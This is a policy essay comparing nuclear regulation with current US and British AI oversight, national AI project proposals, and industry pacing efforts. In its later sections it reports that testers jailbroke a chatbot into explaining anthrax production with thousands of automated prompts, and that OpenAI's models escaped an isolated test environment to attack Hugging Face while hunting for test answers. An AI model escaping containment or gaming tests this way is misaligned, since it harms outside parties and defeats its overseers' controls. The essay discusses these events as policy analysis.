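There was a serious case for keeping promotion and regulation in one agency. After the dispute over the Detroit breeder, congressional staff studied separating them and advised against it, mainly because few qualified people would want a job that consisted only of regulation. Qualified regulators were in fact scarce, because the people who understood reactors were building them. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by only 50 per cent. The average review of an application to build a plant lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

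These figures come from before the split, so they show that a combined agency could also be slow and short of experts. On emergency cooling, the AEC had the experts it needed within its own organisation, at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, but it wrote the interim rules without properly consulting them. Congress also reduced the likely loss of expertise in 1974 by giving the NRC a research office, which could pay the same national laboratories for experiments.

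It is harder to say whether the split slowed nuclear power. American companies ordered no new reactors for many years after 1978, but rising costs, weak demand for electricity and the Three Mile Island accident would explain much of that. The accident also shows that a separate regulator can miss a warning. Walker and Wellock conclude that development goals were less likely to override the NRC's judgement on safety. They worked for the NRC, but the record of the 1960s supports their conclusion.

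### How the US government promotes and buys AI

The Trump administration has begun to call AI "super intelligence". Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says America is in a race and intends to win it. The main scientific effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to research. It brings together 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Oak Ridge. The Energy Department is the successor to the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that promoted nuclear power.

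The Pentagon is a customer of AI companies. In May 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that the Pentagon had agreed with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks. The Commerce Department tests new models and can use its power over exports to keep them off the market.

These duties belong to several departments, so no single official has the control that Shaw had, but every department answers to the President. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate them. Its purpose is to keep the United States ahead, and its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*.

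### The June withdrawal and the Pentagon's dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Ten days before the withdrawal, the executive order that led to Gold Eagle had called for a voluntary system in which companies show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country now has a licensing system.

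The AEC was too slow to stop its industry, but in this case officials stopped Anthropic, a leading company, within days. They may have had good grounds, since its models had become dangerously good at hacking. But the law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing system. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

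That matters because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that a supplier able to influence its own models endangered security. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two conflicting court rulings. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

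The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a supplier will not change or restrict a system during an operation. But the company was trying to limit how a dangerous product could be used, which a safety agency might also want. Other developers have now seen that asking for such limits can harm a company.

### The testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models without the usual safeguards so that it can look for dangerous abilities.

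Since then the centre has lost much of its independence. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. Some officials thought the quarrel with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new executive order. The next director left after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head, and its officials had been instructed to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

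The government says the centre needs to be closer to decision-makers. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. It could use the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Keeping some results secret also makes sense, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals.

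Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that officials have changed a finding, but the public probably wouldn't know if they had. The public learned what the AEC had cut from the Idaho reports only because a lawyer could question Haire and Shaw in public, and because AEC staff sent documents to the critics in unmarked envelopes. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press also stayed anonymous, to protect current staff. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

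Moving the centre out of the administration's control would bring back the staffing problem of 1956. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that make them, and the institute's head under Biden has since joined Anthropic. The NRC could turn to national laboratories that had studied reactors for decades. An independent AI tester could ask the same laboratories for help, but through the Genesis Mission they now work for the part of government that wants to win the AI race.

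## Applying the wartime model to AI safety research

Several writers want the American government to do much more about AI than test new models, and have proposed national projects modelled on the atomic bomb, the moon landing and Operation Warp Speed. The names can mislead, because some of the proposed projects would try to make AI safer while others would mainly build more powerful AI sooner.

### Manhattan, Apollo and Warp Speed

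In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond made an early case for government compulsion. He wanted officials to make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and do safety research together. The government would build secure data centres cut off from outside networks, and companies would have to train and test their riskiest models there. The government would also train models for its own use and let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models.

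Hammond sorted the work into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could use and extend existing models freely. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep secret the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone could use to run the model. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres. Developers have since built models far more powerful than GPT-4, so limits fixed in 2023 would now cover much of the industry, but Hammond expected officials to keep adjusting them.

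Hammond also wanted the government to build models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. Researchers could then study the capabilities of such models years before companies sold similar ones, and might catch one misbehaving under controlled conditions. He accepted that this might produce an AI nobody could control. If the containment failed, the project could cause the disaster he wants to prevent.

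Other proposals put winning the AI race first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it was civilian and public. They feared that a secret military project would make people distrust AI, as the link with weapons had damaged trust in nuclear power. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. Safety and security research is one of their seven objectives, which also include more power stations and wider use of AI across the economy.

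The economist Sebastien Laye, in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), asked the government to set common benchmarks, coordinate computing power and protect companies from spies. He wanted an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one, and was certain that good coordination would produce it within a year. Warp Speed's vaccines still needed a drug regulator's approval, whereas Laye's plan includes tests but no outside body that could reject the result.

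Mowery and colleagues point to a more open precedent, the Human Genome programme. Public agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, funded it and helped to keep the basic knowledge available to any company. A similar AI safety programme could pay for tests and for tools to look inside models, then publish them for every developer. It would need no compulsion and little secrecy. Methods for detecting deception mostly help defenders, but publishing everything would be unwise because some findings, such as a proven way to get a model to explain how to make a weapon, would help attackers.

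| Type of project | What it borrows | Main aim | Place of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AI safety | Compulsion, secure sites, central direction | Understand and control dangerous models, partly by building them | Central |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | A race against a rival | Build AGI first | Secondary |
| Apollo programme for AGI | Public, civilian leadership | Lead in building and using AI | One of seven objectives |
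| Warp Speed for AI | Shared goals and public-private partnership | Automate AI research quickly | Mostly protection from spies |
| Genome-style programme | Open results and several funders | Common tests and tools | Central, if the funders choose it |

One difference between these projects is that finding a new model unsafe is a useful result for a safety project but a delay in a race. The two kinds of work still overlap, because safety researchers need capable models to study, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

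### A single government project

If a government took over AGI development, it would be both the developer and the safety authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission was at its weapons plants. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether a government should do this, but suggests seven ways to make such a project less dangerous.

The most important feature is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse each new training run. A risk team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Technical staff would have to report to leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. The other features cover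 research done by AI systems, relations with foreign governments, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement.

Staff who disagreed with their managers would have a formal channel through which someone else could argue their case, keeping them anonymous. The Atomic Energy Commission's reactor specialists could have benefited from one. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

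These rules are sensible, but they would apply to a project whose leaders wanted to beat a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse asks those leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if new evidence counts against it. A board could hold them to that only if Congress and the President kept supporting the board after it had stopped something expensive.

### Britain's AI taskforce

Britain has come closest to trying the wartime approach on AI safety. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, its aims included a competitive national AI industry and more AI in public services, as well as safety.

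By June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair, safety research had become the priority. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the same freedom to make quick decisions that the vaccine team had had, and said companies would give his team early or priority access to their models. The vaccine team had bought doses, but Hogarth had no proven safe model to buy, so his team set out to test the models the companies were building.

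The taskforce first needed people who could do the tests. In June the science department had one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience. By the end of October the figure was 150 years, and the taskforce had 11 partner organisations (Hogarth, 2023). These numbers show that a government can hire quickly, though they don't measure results. Hiring was still the hardest part of the job, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, because companies offered researchers more money and prestige.

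In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. It also helps to pay for outside research, and in February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million alignment fund, an average of at most £450,000 each. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

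### What the British testers found

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes how four of the institute's experts got an unnamed chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but answered after an algorithm sent it thousands of prompts. The institute's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute reports its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

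These results are valuable, particularly because the testers do not work for the companies. But someone else has to work out how to build a model without the gaps, and the institute cannot stop a company from releasing one that has them. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. The institute's website, however, refers to privileged access to companies' development approaches, so access may vary or be partial.

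Access can also disappear. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it published findings within six days of the model's announcement. In September the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October the testers were examining the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister did not name all of the models, and admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

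A House of Commons committee wants a law that gives officials access to models. The institute would continue to provide evidence, while a new, separate regulator would have the power to pause training or block a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute's testers could then keep working closely with companies without also having to punish them.

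### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,200 employees of the AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

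The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to write it, so it was partly a company position.

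The signatories wanted different things. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and worried that they might become excessive. In September the sponsors of three state AI laws went further, calling on companies in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) to immediately agree a joint framework for pacing. Such a framework would raise the same antitrust problems as any joint delay.

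Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offer a more detailed plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They chose measures that should cost little or do some good even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Officials would first decide at what point automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move people and computers from the riskiest research to safety work, or to serving customers with existing models.

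Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about the science of AI voluntarily, but would legally require them to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents. One bill they discuss would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Their list also includes research on how countries could verify compliance with an agreement. It includes both extending the American lead over China and preparing to cooperate with China, though these aims are in tension. They argue that a lead provides time and bargaining power, though trying to extend it could also persuade Chinese developers to hurry.

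Townhall's column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that every frontier developer pledge to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. By one estimate, developers now use less than 40 per cent to run models for any practical purpose. The pledge would leave less computing power for the race to build better AI, but safety experiments would have to compete for the remaining quarter.

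### When the government is not the only customer

Mowery and colleagues object to copying Manhattan and Apollo for climate policy partly because the government was the only customer for both projects. They add that the price of coal and oil leaves out the damage these fuels cause, so people have too little reason to pay for cleaner energy even after public researchers have invented it. New equipment also has to replace machinery that already works, and the first versions are usually expensive and unreliable. They improve as people use them, but someone has to buy them first. Research funding therefore has to be combined with a carbon tax, an emissions limit or a subsidy.

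The same thing could happen with AI safety. Suppose public researchers invent a monitor that catches most of a model's attempts to deceive its users but makes the model 10 per cent more expensive to run. The wartime Army could have ordered it anyway, but an AI company may leave it out if customers won't pay the extra. Its users would then get no protection from research the government had paid for.

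Gross and Sampat basically agree, but they think the critics chose too narrow an example. OSRD as a whole ran dozens of projects for several armed services and Allied governments, and it often had to persuade reluctant users to change their methods. In those respects it looks more like climate research than the Manhattan Project does. They concede that private companies and households will have to adopt most climate technology, that powerful industries stand to lose, and that worldwide coordination is much harder than cooperation between wartime allies.

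AI safety also consists of many problems, from deception to biological weapons, so a central list and specialist sections like OSRD's would be useful. It is less clear that anyone would have to act on what the sections found.

### Who would use the results

AI safety is in one way an easier problem than climate change, because a handful of developers could bring a good safety method to a large share of users. Governments also buy these models and could require the method in their contracts.

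Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. An American president decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, whereas the head of an AI company decides whether to release a model to millions of users, some of whom mean harm and may misuse it. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But she quotes two experts who point out that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

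A secure government laboratory could study a dangerous model before its release, but it could not protect a hospital from criminals who already have a copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them. Some of the most useful safety research may therefore be for hospitals, water companies and software maintainers, groups that a Manhattan-style project would leave out.

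### Measuring success

General Groves could confirm that the bomb worked by detonating one, and vaccine researchers could count how many volunteers fell ill. Some AI safety work has measures nearly as clear, such as how long experts need to break through a model's safeguards, though even these depend on how hard the experts try. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is at hacking, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

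It is much harder to show that a model will behave well outside a test. A Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed the July statement wrote that "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." The British institute is studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* describes a letter to the prime minister in which the institute said it had found no reliable evidence that present methods could control much more powerful systems.

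A programme that pays for measurable progress may also get results that reveal little about safety. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of all 307,200 neurons, or small processing units, in an older model. About 1,000 of the explanations each accounted for at least 80 per cent of their neuron's behaviour, but the researchers said most of those neurons were not very interesting. If an official had set a target of 10,000 such explanations, a contractor could have met it without learning much about whether the model was safe.

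Mowery and colleagues argue that prizes work only if a judge can state the target precisely and check who has met it. A prize would therefore suit a contest to find faults deliberately hidden in a model, but nobody could yet write the rules for a prize for building a model that will never deceive its users.

### What companies stand to lose

AI companies share some risks. An accident at one company can bring public anger and new laws on all of them, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear operators. They also benefit from research that prevents theft of their models or stops a chatbot from embarrassing them.

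AI companies have also held models back, and carmakers in the 1950s did nothing comparable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman said the company had also paused its model training. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests.

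But OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. The decision shows that a company will accept a short delay for safety, but not what it would do if the delay were a year and its rivals kept selling. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that a company that slows down alone risks commercial defeat.

Companies have the most to lose from a finding that nobody can yet control a whole class of models, but the government would lose too. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so such a finding would also hurt pension funds and tax revenue. OSRD's officials never had to weigh a laboratory result against its effect on the stock market.

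### People and computers

In 1940 most of the scientists OSRD needed worked at universities, and few had a financial interest in the results of their work. The leading AI researchers now work for AI companies. Most staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers to join. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. A government can find some people willing to make such sacrifices, but it would be rash to rely on them to staff a large programme.

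A government that contracts out research still needs its own experts. In 1971 Britain gave its health department money to commission medical research as a customer would, on the principle that the department knew what patients needed. Mowery and colleagues recount that officials lacked the expertise to come up with projects, and the government dropped the scheme in 1981. An AI agency without that expertise would end up relying on the companies to tell it what work to commission from them.

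The cost of computing has become a bigger obstacle since Hammond wrote. He put the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the training of GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so the Manhattan Project's budget would have paid to train at least 120 such models. Chessen and Martell expected that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, about four times that budget.

But much safety research doesn't require training a new frontier model. University researchers can test existing models and monitoring methods, or study the internals of smaller models, if companies give them access. A few hundred million dollars, more than Britain's 60 projects cost, could still make a difference to this kind of work.

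### When more projects add to the danger

A failed vaccine project during the pandemic wasted money but did not make the virus worse, whereas an AI project can do harm even if its purpose is safety. For example, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test.

Suppose that several teams each train a powerful model to study how to control it. As in the earlier example of parallel approaches, each has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a good method. Suppose also that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and that an accident does three times as much harm as a good method does good. The fifth team raises the chance of success by 7.2 percentage points and the chance of an accident by 1.84 points. Tripled to reflect the greater harm, the added risk counts as 5.5 points, so the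 fifth team is worth having. The sixth team adds only 5.0 points of success against 5.4 points of weighted risk, so the government should stop at five.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example illustrates why the case for parallel work depends on what the teams are doing. Six groups add little danger if they study the same existing model through a secure connection, but if each group trains its own model, the government may be funding the race it fears.

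Hammond would put the riskiest experiments in isolated government data centres, which should reduce the chance of an accident. But the models that attacked Hugging Face also started in an isolated environment, and they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet.

### How far people agree about the threat

Roosevelt's advisers disagreed about how to build an atomic bomb, but hardly any doubted that a German one would be a catastrophe. People who work on AI disagree about the danger itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is very great, complained that "Pacing the Frontier" was too mild. He says experts are divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent, and he thinks engineers who disagreed that much about whether a bridge was safe would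 close it. Fist and colleagues are much less sure that automated research will speed up AI dramatically or create severe risks. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed the statement because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

People also disagree about who the enemy is. The commission that called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AI was worried about China, while many safety researchers are worried about the models themselves. A faster American programme might help against China but increase the risk from the models.

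This disagreement matters less for research than for a halt. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a $10 billion research programme would cut its probability by a tenth. At a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the programme is worth $20 billion, so both of the groups Soares describes should support it. A $1 trillion halt that removed the danger would be worth $9 trillion to someone who put the chance at 90 per cent, but only $200 billion to someone who put it at 2 per cent. Someone who put it at one in 2,000 would reject both the programme and the halt.
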